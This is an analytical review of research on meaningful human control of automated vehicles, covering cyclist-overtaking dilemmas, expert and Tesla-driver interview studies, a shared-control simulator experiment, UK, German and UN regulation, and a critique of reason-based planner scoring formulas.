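The word "imminent" is the weak point, because it excludes harm that builds up gradually. Suppose that following a cyclist along a solid line leads to a crash once in a million times, because somebody further back loses patience. No collision is imminent at any single moment, yet a fleet that meets this situation 20 million times a year will be involved in about 20 such crashes. D'Amato and colleagues would answer that the rule should change, and the British exception for slow cyclists shows that lawmakers can do this. Changing the rule seems the better remedy here, because everyone can foresee this conflict, and an emergency exception in the planner is meant for conflicts that nobody could settle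 in advance. Vehicles would lose some time until the law changed, and D'Amato and colleagues accept that strict compliance may reduce mobility.

Their emergency exception is arguably too narrow because it covers only imminent collisions. It would not let an automated vehicle speed for the passenger with the heart attack, although they quote a Californian judge who wrote, in a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

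They also disagree with the Delft principle about whether to rank people at all. Their planner gives no group priority and must treat each person with the care that the law requires. If a car is coming the other way when the pedestrian steps out, the vehicle must brake in its own lane, even though it will hit the pedestrian, because swerving would endanger someone uninvolved in the conflict. A planner that always put the most vulnerable first might swerve, since the people in the oncoming car are better protected. Suryana and colleagues wrote their principle for routine driving. To extend it to crashes, they would have to show why uninvolved people should bear that danger.

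### How experts reason about crashes

In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) put two crash dilemmas to 46 experts, 33 of whom had worked directly on developing automated vehicles. In one, the vehicle rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls into the road, and the vehicle must either hit it, killing the occupant, or swerve onto the pavement, killing a pedestrian. Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives at stake, and ten said that obeying the rules mattered most. Suryana and colleagues cite these interviews as evidence of a broad consensus on minimising risk, which overstates the agreement these counts show.

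Several of Milford's experts also used the rules to decide who should be hit in a crash, whereas behind the cyclist the solid line only holds the vehicle back. One expert would not program a car to cross a double yellow line and hit somebody there, and preferred that it hit the pedestrian who was on the wrong side of the road. Another wanted the car to stay off the pavement even if its occupants died, because the pedestrian there had nothing to do with the danger. In the Delft case, the most vulnerable person is also behaving lawfully, so the ranking cannot show whether experts would still put the cyclist first if the cyclist were riding on the wrong side.

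One of Milford's experts objected to exceptions, saying that a programmer who starts to list them will never finish. This objection applies to a list of permitted violations, but much less to a single general test such as the one for imminent collisions.

The interviewers in Milford's study also challenged people's answers by changing details, such as adding passengers or making a pedestrian younger. Of the 40 experts who gave usable answers, 13 kept their opinion in both dilemmas, 16 changed it in at least one and 11 wavered. Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, similarly found that adding time pressure and an option beyond the usual two shifted survey answers. The Delft interviewer did not challenge anyone, so the rankings may be less stable than they look, and some might have changed if the queue had been longer or the passenger had had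 a better excuse.

### When the reasons leave the choice open

Some conflicts may have no single right answer, even under a better principle. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the theory of meaningful human control has overlooked this possibility. Reasons underdetermine a choice when they show neither that one option is better nor that the two are equally good. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but they do not seem exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, and for most people it would not. The choice between a lawful wait and a considerate but unlawful overtake may be similar, since shortening the wait by ten seconds would be unlikely to settle it.

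Kozlovski considers three remedies from the literature and finds all of them insufficient:

- A vehicle could track only justifying reasons and ignore mere motives. But justifying reasons are often the very ones that leave a choice open, as they do with the two careers. Such a vehicle might also refuse to drive a gambling addict to a casino, because there is no good reason to go.
- Designers could set explicit moral limits on what the vehicle considers, for example by forbidding it to judge a passenger's destination. This deals with the gambler but leaves the conflicts that arise within the limits.
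- Designers could give each reason a value according to its closeness to the vehicle's behaviour. The vehicle would then always get an answer, but only because somebody had invented a unit of measurement that may not exist.

The last criticism applies fully to planners that add up weighted scores, but less to the scale of near and far reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio only rank reasons, and their sample rule for choosing between them uses no numbers. But the rule fails when two conflicting reasons are at the same point on the scale, as the cyclist's safety and the traffic law arguably are.

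A defender of the theory can also reply that tracking requires the vehicle's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons, even when they do not single out one best action. If the reasons permit both waiting and overtaking, a vehicle that waits is still tracking them, provided that it would act differently if they changed. It also needs to be consistent, because cyclists could not predict a fleet that chose at random.

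Kozlovski suggests that a system could recognise such open cases and refer them to a person. The person's decision would come too late at a merge, where the lane runs out within seconds, but a vehicle behind a cyclist can wait for a remote operator to decide. Designers could also replace a vague standard with a precise one, such as counting an overtake as safe only with 200 metres of visible road and a gap of 1.5 metres. Or they could follow the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that people can create a reason for one of two such options by committing themselves to it. For a whole fleet, however, a manufacturer or a public authority would have to make that commitment.

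The problem affects tracing too. An engineer who says the vehicle overtook because the cyclist seemed uneasy has given a reason for overtaking, but she has not explained why it outweighed the good reasons to wait. Whoever answers for the vehicle therefore has to know how its designers decided between conflicting reasons.

The Delft experts assumed different laws and levels of automation, and some of them may be wrong, so their disagreement does not prove that the cyclist case is one of these.

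### Whose reasons are they?

Veluwenkamp (2022) raises a problem about whom reasons belong to. If a man ought to visit a woman because she is his mother, his reason is agent-relative, since it depends on who he is. If he ought to visit her because it would make somebody happy, his reason is agent-neutral and applies equally to anyone else who could do the same. Under classical utilitarianism, everyone ought to bring about as much happiness as possible, so all reasons are agent-neutral.

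Supporters of meaningful human control want the theory to show who is responsible when a vehicle does harm. Some expect tracking to help, because they think the people whose reasons the vehicle follows are the ones in control of it. But if all reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that they apply equally to everyone, then avoiding harm to a cyclist is as much a reason for the passenger as for the designer or the policymaker. The vehicle's response to that reason doesn't show which of them is in control. Tracking can therefore identify the responsible person only if some reasons differ from person to person, which a widely held family of moral theories denies. Even if some reasons do differ, identifying that person is still difficult in traffic, because everyone plausibly shares the weightiest reasons, such as not injuring people.

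Veluwenkamp identifies three options. Supporters can accept the commitment and its drawbacks. They can let vehicles track motives, which always belong to a particular person, but then they can no longer rely on the theories of responsibility behind their own, and the impatient driver's motives would count again. Or they can stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use tracing instead. Veluwenkamp prefers the last option. It suits manoeuvre planning because a vehicle that leaves a cyclist enough room is responding to the right reason, whoever that reason belongs to.

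The argument also affects how to read the Delft ranking, which gave each person a single intention. A decent passenger wants the cyclist to be unharmed as well as to arrive on time, and many cyclists are willing to pull in for a driver who has waited. The three-part principle does not require each reason to belong to a particular person. It can put the most vulnerable first because they could suffer the most harm, which is a reason for everyone. But if Veluwenkamp is right, giving the policymaker's reasons priority in a vehicle does not by itself make the policymaker answerable for a crash.

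## What falls to designers, operators and policymakers

Someone has to decide in advance whether a vehicle may cross a solid line to pass a cyclist, and be accountable for the result, though these need not be the same person. The Delft interviews offer only indirect evidence about who should do either. Suryana and colleagues recorded whose reasons the experts cited, but did not interview designers, operators and policymakers as separate groups, so the interviews cannot show that the groups disagree.

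### Whose reasons the experts cited

The experts connected normative reasons mostly with distant groups, such as lawmakers and the public, and other reasons more often with occupants and designers. Part of this pattern comes from how the data were coded. Road users, including pedestrians and cyclists, appeared in every layer, and Suryana and colleagues take this to mean that the experts considered them important throughout.

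The team's large table of results allows a rough check. Each entry lists the people connected with a behaviour, and 29 of the 52 cells have at least one entry. The counts below show how many of those 29 cells include each group, with supervising drivers counted as occupants.

| Level of behaviour | Filled cells | Lawmakers | Public, local community | Designers | Occupants | Road users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
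| Normative | 7 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Strategic | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Tactical | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Operational | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Lawmakers and the public appear only at the normative level, as the pattern would suggest, but the other groups fit the pattern less well. Road users dominate the tactical level but are missing from the operational level, and designers are missing from the tactical level, where the planner operates. The table can differ from the reported pattern because it sorts behaviours, while the pattern concerns reasons. At the tactical level, the team probably named the people who experience the behaviour, so the zero for designers does not mean that tactical driving falls outside their job.

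At the tactical level, the people with most at stake are therefore mostly outside the vehicle and have little influence on how it drives. A supervising driver can at least brake or switch the system off, but a cyclist depends on designers to anticipate her needs and on policymakers to require designers to meet them.

### What designers owe a driver who may not be watching

The traffic psychologist wanted constant monitoring of the road and warned against relying on drivers to stay alert, because people often stop paying attention once automation does most of the driving. The researcher on road users and infrastructure asked for enough warning before a driver takes back control, because a confused driver may respond dangerously. The user experience researcher similarly asked for a fallback for human mistakes.

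The results also list keeping the driver engaged. This is compatible with not depending on the driver if designers treat the two as separate safeguards, assuming that the driver will miss a warning but still trying to prevent it. However, the two aims favour different designs, because an engaged driver needs something to do, and a vehicle that drives well without help leaves the driver very little to do.

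With takeover times of 2 to 26 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels between 28 and 361 metres before the driver takes control. A warning that suits the slowest driver would have to come some 360 metres before the driver needs to act, which is impossible if a cyclist is just around a bend. The vehicle can gain time there by slowing down and following the cyclist, but it can't do this halfway through an overtake. A planner should therefore start only manoeuvres that the vehicle can finish or abandon by itself.

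Suryana and colleagues observe that vigilance and control transition matter most at L2 and L3, where the vehicle still needs a human as its fallback. At L4 and L5, trade-offs between fairness, efficiency and comfort become more important. The team advises developers of L2 and L3 vehicles to prioritise clear takeover cues, and developers of L4 and L5 vehicles to focus on conflicts between fairness and efficiency and on behaviour that other people can understand. The team did not ask experts to compare levels, so this distinction is largely its own interpretation. It is sensible, since takeover cues are useful only when a human is available to take over.

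| Level | Who deals with what the software cannot handle | What designers have to get right |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | The driver, at any moment and often without warning | Attention, and easy correction of the vehicle |
| L3 | The driver, after a request | Early warning, and a safe response if nobody reacts |
| L4 | The vehicle, perhaps with remote help | A safe stop, and a fair balance of interests without a driver |
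| L5 | The vehicle, on any road | The same, without limits on place or conditions |

Continuous monitoring becomes more important when nobody in the vehicle is watching the road, while the other considerations become less so. Some handovers remain at L4, because a blocked vehicle may need help from a remote operator, who needs a clear account of the situation just as a driver does.

The larger change is in who decides on exceptions to traffic rules. At L2, a driver who loses patience behind a cyclist can take the wheel and cross the line to pass, and the manufacturer never has to say whether that was right. If an L4 vehicle has no steering wheel, the manufacturer has to build the exception into the software, let a remote operator allow it, or leave the vehicle waiting behind cyclists until the law changes.

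### How Tesla drivers supervise

*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) is a reanalysis of 99 of 103 interviews with people who used either of two Tesla L2 systems, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a test version that also handled turns and city streets. The other four interviews were left out because they were in German. The participants came mainly from Tesla groups on social media, and Tesla had chosen the FSD Beta users partly for their safety scores. They were probably keener on the technology, and more careful with it, than the average owner.

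Drivers must agree to keep their hands on the wheel and remain responsible for the car before they can use Tesla's Autopilot. Researchers used Tesla's instructions as a test of tracing, checking whether drivers kept their hands on the wheel, stayed alert, were ready to intervene and accepted responsibility.

Of 99 drivers, 39 described keeping both hands on the wheel, 13 described keeping only one there, and 16 said it depended on which system they were using. Some drivers were counted under several headings and others under none. Drivers with a hand on the wheel were not necessarily paying attention. Some rested a hand on it just heavily enough to register on the sensor, and one said of responding to the car's prompts, "I'll just jiggle the wheel a little bit".

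Alertness varied with the system for 26 drivers, and readiness to intervene did for 28. They were generally more relaxed with Autopilot, which they trusted, and more watchful with FSD Beta, which they expected to make mistakes. Better automation can therefore make drivers worse at supervising it. However, the type of road could explain part of the difference, because people often used Autopilot on motorways and FSD Beta in more complicated traffic. Seven drivers mentioned motorways when discussing alertness, and some of them admitted to paying less attention there.

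Nineteen drivers said they accepted responsibility, including one who expected to lose in court if he blamed Autopilot. The team reports no opposing view, but it kept only themes that at least five drivers mentioned, so up to four drivers could have rejected responsibility without appearing in the results. The test also uses Tesla's allocation of responsibility, so it shows whether drivers accept the role the company gave them. Tracing also depends on whether they understand the system well enough to carry out that role.

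The interviews also contain some evidence that drivers and designers want different things, which the expert study could not provide. The researchers used drivers' comments on four safety features to judge whether each feature had worked as Tesla describes it and whether the driver felt safe with it. Lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring met both tests in over 80% of mentions. Sometimes a feature worked as described but the driver disliked the result. One car stayed in its lane but passed parked vehicles too closely for the driver's comfort, and another braked hard for a car that was turning some 200 metres ahead. No driver was happy with a feature that failed to work as described. The evidence about designers is indirect, since the researchers took Tesla's intentions from its website.

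### Two ways to share a steering wheel

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator experiment on overtaking with 24 people aged 23 to 36, most of them students or researchers in Delft. They wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The car drove along a two-way rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, and participants could steer but not brake. They had to overtake vehicles moving at 40 km/h while avoiding oncoming traffic. Once in every automated trial, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the motorcycle, and the car would hit it unless the driver intervened.

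Each participant drove four trials in each of two modes. Under haptic shared control, the driver and the software turn the wheel together, and the driver feels the software's force. Under traded control, only one of them steers at a time. A driver who applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque (twisting force) took over completely, and the software started to regain control once the torque had stayed below that level for a second.

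| Measure | Traded control compared with shared control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | 1.33 standard deviations longer |
| Number of takeovers | 1.37 standard deviations fewer |
| Strongest force on the wheel | 0.57 standard deviations higher |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.35 standard deviations shorter |

The team had predicted all four differences. It had also predicted four others, including a smoother path under shared control, but found no evidence for them.

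The two largest differences depend partly on how the team defined a reaction or takeover. Under traded control, the team counted one when the driver used enough force to switch the software off. Under shared control, it counted one when driver and software began to push in opposite directions, which could happen if the driver merely held the wheel firmly while the software applied force to turn it. Time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the motorcycle if neither changed course or speed, is defined the same way in both modes, so it is better evidence that shared control left drivers a wider margin, although the difference is modest.

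Participants felt responsible in both modes. Their responsibility ratings did not differ significantly between modes, and were not clearly related to how often they intervened or how far they moved the car from the software's path. In written answers, they said they felt more responsible when overtaking, in other dangerous moments, and when they distrusted the system, and less responsible on monotonous stretches and in light traffic. One person felt less responsible when shared control forced the car into a movement, and another when traded control left them with nothing to do.

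The instructions told participants that the system might fail and that they needed to intervene when it behaved unsafely. George and colleagues conclude that telling drivers about their responsibility was enough to make them accept it, even though the system may have limited their ability to act on it. If so, a manufacturer could use written instructions alone to get drivers to accept blame for a crash, without giving them a realistic chance to prevent it. But every automated trial contained a near-collision, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the instructions from that of repeated danger.

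A proposition attached to Suryana's dissertation holds that the only way to keep operators feeling responsible is to make them continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. The Tesla interviews fit this, since drivers watched the less trusted system more closely. But "only" is too strong, because nobody has compared perceived danger with other ways of keeping people involved, such as regular steering tasks. Designers who followed the advice would also have to make a safe car feel unsafe, which conflicts with the comfort and acceptance that other experts asked for. The traffic psychologist's advice not to depend on an alert driver avoids this problem, but following it would require much better software.

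The experiment also shows that a driver's impressions reveal little about tracking. George and colleagues predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they felt, and confirmed one. The more driver and software struggled over the wheel, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. The software followed a pre-recorded path and did not adapt to anyone, so gentle steering can make people feel that a car understands them when it is not responding to their reasons. Contrary to the team's prediction, drivers who reacted later also tended to feel more in control. A manufacturer that relied on satisfaction surveys could therefore conclude that drivers have meaningful human control when they only find the steering pleasant.

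George and colleagues present the results as preliminary because the sample was small and similar in background, and both modes were simple versions without audible warnings. The lack of a brake also matters, since slowing down is an obvious response to danger. Neither this study nor the Tesla interviews measured takeovers by an impatient driver when nothing has failed, which five Delft experts predicted behind the cyclist. Neither involved remote operators, who cannot feel the steering wheel and may know the road only from cameras.

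### Who may permit a manoeuvre that breaks a rule

The three-part principle from the Delft interviews allows carefully constrained exceptions to traffic law, but does not specify who should authorise them. Under British law, most of that decision is made before the vehicle reaches the road. The UK government's *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (2026) explains that a vehicle passes the self-driving test in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 if it can travel autonomously "safely and legally". The Secretary of State for Transport applies the test and must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles.

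The Act treats travel as legal if the risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, which allows for an occasional mistake. A planner designed to cross solid lines whenever a queue forms would be much harder to reconcile with the Act. The British exception for slow cyclists does not raise this difficulty, because lawmakers have already approved it.

The government published a draft of the statement in June 2026. According to the law firm CMS, in *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the draft contains ten principles and the consultation ran until 9 September. The principles cover vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, interaction with other road users and road conditions. These themes can conflict when a vehicle is behind a slow cyclist, as the experts' reasons do, and listing them does not determine which should take priority.

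The draft would require automated vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which the government considers a higher standard than the average driver. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this too low for machines. One warned that a stricter standard could make vehicles so cautious that human drivers around them become aggressive. Several Delft experts had the same worry about drivers queuing behind the cyclist.

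To judge the standard of automated driving, the British driving-test and vehicle-certification agencies have adapted the framework that examiners use for human drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, which would use as its benchmark a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Both approaches assess how the vehicle behaves, so regulators don't have to wait for crash statistics. This suits manoeuvres such as following a cyclist, where most mistakes cause no crash.

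A 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act created the role of technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate a driverless vehicle during operation and approve manoeuvres for it, including some that break traffic law. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must first enter a minimal-risk state, which normally means stopping in a safe place with its hazard lights on. It then proposes manoeuvres and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge them, and the supervisor decides whether to approve one. The vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people.

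The German procedure suits a vehicle stuck behind double-parked cars. It suits a vehicle behind a slow cyclist less well. That vehicle can lawfully continue at the cyclist's speed, so on a plain reading it does not meet the condition for asking the supervisor. The procedure therefore deals with blockages more than with delays. It makes responsibility easier to trace because an identifiable person approves a particular manoeuvre. But that person can fairly be held responsible only if the data give them a proper view of the road and they have enough time to study it.

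International rules leave the question largely to national law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global regulation for fully autonomous driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, lists it as number 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The British government expected it to come into force in early 2027.

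Under the regulation, manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that they do so through a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. They must also monitor and report on their vehicles' performance on the road. The general standard is again a competent and careful human driver. Type approval covers a vehicle's design and the manufacturer's methods, but it does not authorise crossing a particular line on a particular road. A manufacturer that wants its planner to make such exceptions still needs support from the traffic law of each country where it operates.

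### When a regulator steps in

Authorities can also withdraw permission once vehicles are in service. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. Six days earlier, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101. On another freeway, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

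The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) and said the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones despite corrective measures. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries, and in mid-November it was working with the state to resume service. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that safety problems had already led to a halt earlier in the year.

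The Delft experts worried mainly about vehicles that follow rules too rigidly. Waymo's cars failed to follow temporary instructions that override ordinary lane markings. These incidents also complicate the link between policymakers and distant reasons, because a patrol officer who holds back traffic exercises public authority right in front of the car, and the planner has seconds to respond. Designers therefore cannot treat the state's reasons only as fixed rules loaded in advance.

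A good overall safety record does not rule out failures of this kind. The British consultation cites research by Waymo covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers. This is strong evidence about crashes on the roads where the cars drove, but it is little evidence of whether they recognise a closed lane, since a car can enter a construction zone many times before anyone gets hurt.

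The ban also shows that this kind of intervention is blunt. By barring the fleet from a whole class of roads, the department removed the hazard at once, but it did not settle how the planner should weigh a closure against its planned route. Waymo's designers still have to solve that problem and convince the department that they have.

### Gaps that remain

*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports the views of 11 experts from universities, applied research, industry and government at a workshop in Delft. Unlike the interview study, the workshop brought several of the relevant roles together. The paper does not separate the views by sector, though, so the results cannot show disagreement between roles either. Calvert and Zgonnikov found general agreement on each point, did not ask which mattered most, and note that the views are not necessarily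 their own.

The participants considered existing policies vague and said that regulators interpret them differently. They saw no clear legal guidance on how to build meaningful human control into a vehicle or check for it. They also objected that assigning legal liability to someone does not make that person responsible in any deeper sense. A law can hold the driver liable even if the driver had no realistic way to prevent the crash. The law then puts pressure on someone who cannot fix the problem, so the problem persists.

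Because a software update can change how a car behaves without any change to its hardware, workshop participants proposed continuous certification that covers new software. They also wanted ongoing driver assessment, with regular checks or simulator training like that of airline pilots, because current driving tests mostly examine control of an ordinary car. These proposals could be expensive and unpopular with drivers, and participants did not estimate their costs or test whether they would prevent crashes.

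Regulators have since acted on some of these points. The new international regulation requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service, and the British Act requires the Secretary of State to assess the self-driving fleet's performance every year. These measures should make it easier to notice when an update has made a planner worse, but they do not establish whether a particular driver understands what has changed.

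Calvert and Zgonnikov argue that regulators can no longer assess drivers and vehicles separately. The British draft principles concentrate on the vehicle and leave the handover to other parts of the regulatory framework. Unless those parts test driver and vehicle together, a car that gives 10 seconds' warning and a driver who needs 20 could each pass their own test but be unable to complete a handover safely on a slip road.

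## Turning reasons into scores a planner can use

A motion planner compares possible paths by calculating a number for each one, so it can take a cyclist's safety or a passenger's hurry into account only if those reasons are also expressed as numbers. The Delft group tried this in two computer simulations published in 2025, both with a car behind a slow cyclist. In one, supervising software scores how well the car's behaviour suits each of three people and triggers a new path when any score falls too low. In the other, the software scores four candidate paths and compares the totals.

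### Three scores and a threshold

In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) model a policymaker who wants cars to keep to their lane, a cyclist who wants to ride safely and comfortably, and a driver who wants to arrive quickly. Each person's score is 1 when the car's behaviour fully satisfies them and approaches 0 as the behaviour gets worse for them. In the formulas below, exp(*x*) is about 2.718 raised to the power *x*, so exp(0) is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37.

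The policymaker's score depends on *y*, the car's distance from the centre line in metres, which is positive in its own lane and negative in the oncoming lane:

*policymaker* = 1 if *y* > 0, otherwise exp(*k* · *y*)

The cyclist's score is a safety part multiplied by a comfort part. Here *d* is the distance between car and cyclist in metres, and *t*₁ is the total time in seconds that the car has spent within 8 metres of the cyclist:

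*safety* = 1 if *d* > 8, otherwise exp(−*k* · (8 − *d*))

*comfort* = 1 if *d* > 8 or *t*₁ < 5, otherwise exp(−*k* · (*t*₁ − 5))

For the driver, *t*₂ is the total time the car has spent within 12 metres of the cyclist:

*driver* = 1 if *d* > 12 or *t*₂ < 10, otherwise exp(−*k* · (*t*₂ − 10))

The constant *k*, which is 0.2 in all four formulas, sets how fast a score falls once the behaviour has passed a limit. The supervising software calls for a new path as soon as anyone's score drops below 0.7. This happens about 1.78 metres or seconds beyond the limit, because exp(−0.2 × 1.78) ≈ 0.7.

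| Score | What lowers it | Where it reaches 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Driving over the centre line | 1.78 metres over |
| Cyclist's safety | Being closer than 8 metres | 6.2 metres away |
| Cyclist's comfort | Staying within 8 metres for more than 5 seconds | After 6.8 seconds |
| Driver | Staying within 12 metres for more than 10 seconds | After 11.8 seconds |

The safety formula above corrects a sign error in the paper, which has *d* − 8 instead of 8 − *d*. With the paper's version, the cyclist's score would rise as the car came closer. At 3 metres it would be 2.72 instead of 0.37, on a scale that should end at 1. The simulation probably used the right sign, since the cyclist's score dropped while the car was passing. Suryana reprints the wrong version in one chapter of the 2026 dissertation and uses the right one in the next.

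The planner joins short ready-made movements into the path with the lowest total penalty. Length, sharp turns, closeness to obstacles and entering forbidden areas all add to the penalty. Normally the penalty for entering a forbidden area is so high that the planner never routes the vehicle into one. When a score falls below 0.7, the planner can temporarily lower that penalty and search again.

Without the supervising software, the car stayed behind the cyclist, repeatedly slowing down and speeding up, and reached its goal after 35 seconds. With it, the car followed for about 11 seconds, then crossed into the other lane, passed the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds. Suryana and colleagues report that the driver's score triggered the change at 11.5 seconds. By their formula, the score could not have reached 0.7 before 11.8 seconds, so the printed values may differ slightly from those in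 the code.

The 17 seconds saved are weak evidence for the method, because the car without supervision could not cross the line. The comparison mostly confirms that overtaking a slow cyclist is quicker than following one. A planner allowed to cross from the start would presumably have been faster still. The simulation does show that the scores can run alongside an existing planner and change its path while the car is driving, without a rebuild of the controller.

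### What the constants decide

A car 1.75 metres over the line has a policymaker's score of exp(−0.35), or just over 0.70, which is still above the threshold. If lanes are 3.5 metres wide, as in the group's other simulation, that car is in the middle of the oncoming lane. It could drive there indefinitely without the policymaker's score triggering the supervising software. If *k* were 2 instead of 0.2, the score would fall to 0.7 at 18 centimetres over the line. Choosing between these values means judging how serious it is to cross a solid line, which the experts disagreed about.

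Using one value of *k* everywhere also fixes how one person's concerns trade off against another's. A metre over the line lowers the policymaker's score as much as an extra second of waiting lowers the driver's, or an extra second of close following lowers the cyclist's comfort score. Suryana and colleagues say designers can adjust the constants, but they do not argue for these trade-offs. They base the distance and time limits on studies of cyclists and drivers. For the exponential shape, they cite research by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on how people misjudge probabilities, which is weak support for a formula about metres and seconds.

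The driver's formula has a more serious flaw, because it measures time spent close to the bicycle rather than time lost. The driver's score returns to 1 as soon as the car is more than 12 metres behind. A car that follows at 13 metres for half an hour therefore gets a perfect score for all three people, since it keeps to its lane and leaves the cyclist alone, even though the driver will be just as late as if he were 5 metres behind. Like the image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow around them, the formula relies on a sign that is usually present with the thing it should measure. Here the sign is closeness to the bicycle, but the driver can be delayed without being close. The formula also has no input for the driver's appointment, so the score would fall just as fast on a leisurely Sunday drive.

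The 8-metre limit is a problem for the cyclist's score. It makes sense when the car is behind the bicycle, but the same formula applies when the car is alongside, and nobody can pass a cyclist at 8 metres on an ordinary two-lane road. If the middle of the car is 2.5 metres from the cyclist, the safety score is 0.33. Every realistic overtake therefore pushes the cyclist's score well below 0.7 and, if the rule is applied literally, should trigger another search for a path halfway through the manoeuvre. Separate limits for following and passing would solve this.

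A low score also does not determine how the car should respond. If the car is too close to the cyclist, it can drop back or overtake, and dropping back breaks no law. The supervising software only requests a new path, and the car can then cross the line because the planner's penalty for entering forbidden areas is lower. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger does not resolve conflicts between people, and they leave the choice among alternatives to future work. They also note that thresholds cannot capture how a driver judges oncoming traffic or visibility in hilly country.

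In the simulation, the driver's impatience triggered the overtake, and there was no queue behind the car. The three-part principle that the same group drew from its interviews forbids an exception made only for the occupants' convenience. The overtake may also have relieved the cyclist by ending a period of close following, but the car could have done the same by slowing down.

### Four paths and a weighted sum

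Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, turn to the choice among paths. Their car encounters a cyclist riding at 5 km/h, about walking pace, on a rural road with a limit of 30 km/h and nothing coming the other way. It can pass with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. Each path receives a total score:

*S*(*T*) = *B*(*w*) · Σᵢ *wᵢ* Σⱼ *αᵢⱼ* *Fᵢⱼ*(*T*, *E*)

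- *T* is the candidate path, and *E* describes how everyone else on the road moves in the meantime.
- *Fᵢⱼ* is how well the path satisfies reason *j* of person *i*, from 0 to 1. It is the average of that person's score over all the time steps of the path.
- *αᵢⱼ* is the importance of reason *j* to person *i*. Each person's values add up to 1. In the simulation everyone has only one reason, so *α* is 1 throughout.
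- *wᵢ* is the weight of person *i*. The weights of the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist also add up to 1.
- *B*(*w*) is a balance function, which is lower the more unequal the weights are.

The individual scores use essentially the same formulas as before, with the sign in the cyclist's formula corrected. In the dissertation, Suryana adds the rule that the planner selects the path with the highest *S*.

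With the driver, cyclist and policymaker each weighted at one third, passing with a small gap scored best and staying behind scored worst. Passing with a small gap also scored best when the driver's weight was high, but passing with a large gap did when the cyclist's weight was high, and staying behind did when the policymaker's was. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which path scored best.

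Suryana and colleagues describe the winning path as one with minimal clearance and limited concern for the cyclist. This result fits poorly with the interviews, in which most experts ranked the cyclist first. Equal weights give the driver's hurry the same importance as the cyclist's safety, though no expert ranked the two equally.

The formulas suggest why the small gap won. Suppose the cyclist rides 2.5 metres from the centre line and the middle of the car is exactly on the line as it passes. If the car moves out by another half metre, the cyclist's safety score rises from 0.33 to 0.37, while the policymaker's score falls from 1 to 0.90. The policymaker's loss is almost three times the cyclist's gain because the cyclist's curve has flattened out this far inside the 8-metre limit, whereas the policymaker's curve is steepest just beyond the line. With equal weights, moving out therefore lowers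 the combined score. The cyclist would need nearly three times the policymaker's weight for moving out to raise it.

Multiplying safety by comfort makes this worse. If the car has spent 10 seconds close behind, the comfort part is down to 0.37, and the extra half metre adds only about 0.01 to the cyclist's score instead of 0.04. The longer the car has stayed close behind the cyclist, the less the score rises when it leaves more room. Adding the two parts would not have this effect.

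Averaging over time probably contributes too. Suppose that on a 20-second path the cyclist's score is 0.3 for the four seconds of the overtake and 1 for the rest. The average is 0.86, which is higher than a steady 0.8 for following at a moderate distance. Averaging is reasonable for comfort, since a short annoyance is better than a long one, but not for safety, because the car is most likely to hit the cyclist during the four seconds alongside. Using the lowest score along the path would stop the safer seconds from offsetting those four, and Suryana notes in the dissertation that designers could replace the plain average.

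Whether staying behind ranks last depends on which other paths are compared. If the limits are the same as in the supervision study, all the individual scores are 1 beyond 12 metres. A fifth path, in which the car drops back to 13 metres and stays there, would then score almost perfectly and beat all three overtakes. The simulation is better evidence of how sensitive such scores are to what goes into them than of what a car should do behind a cyclist.

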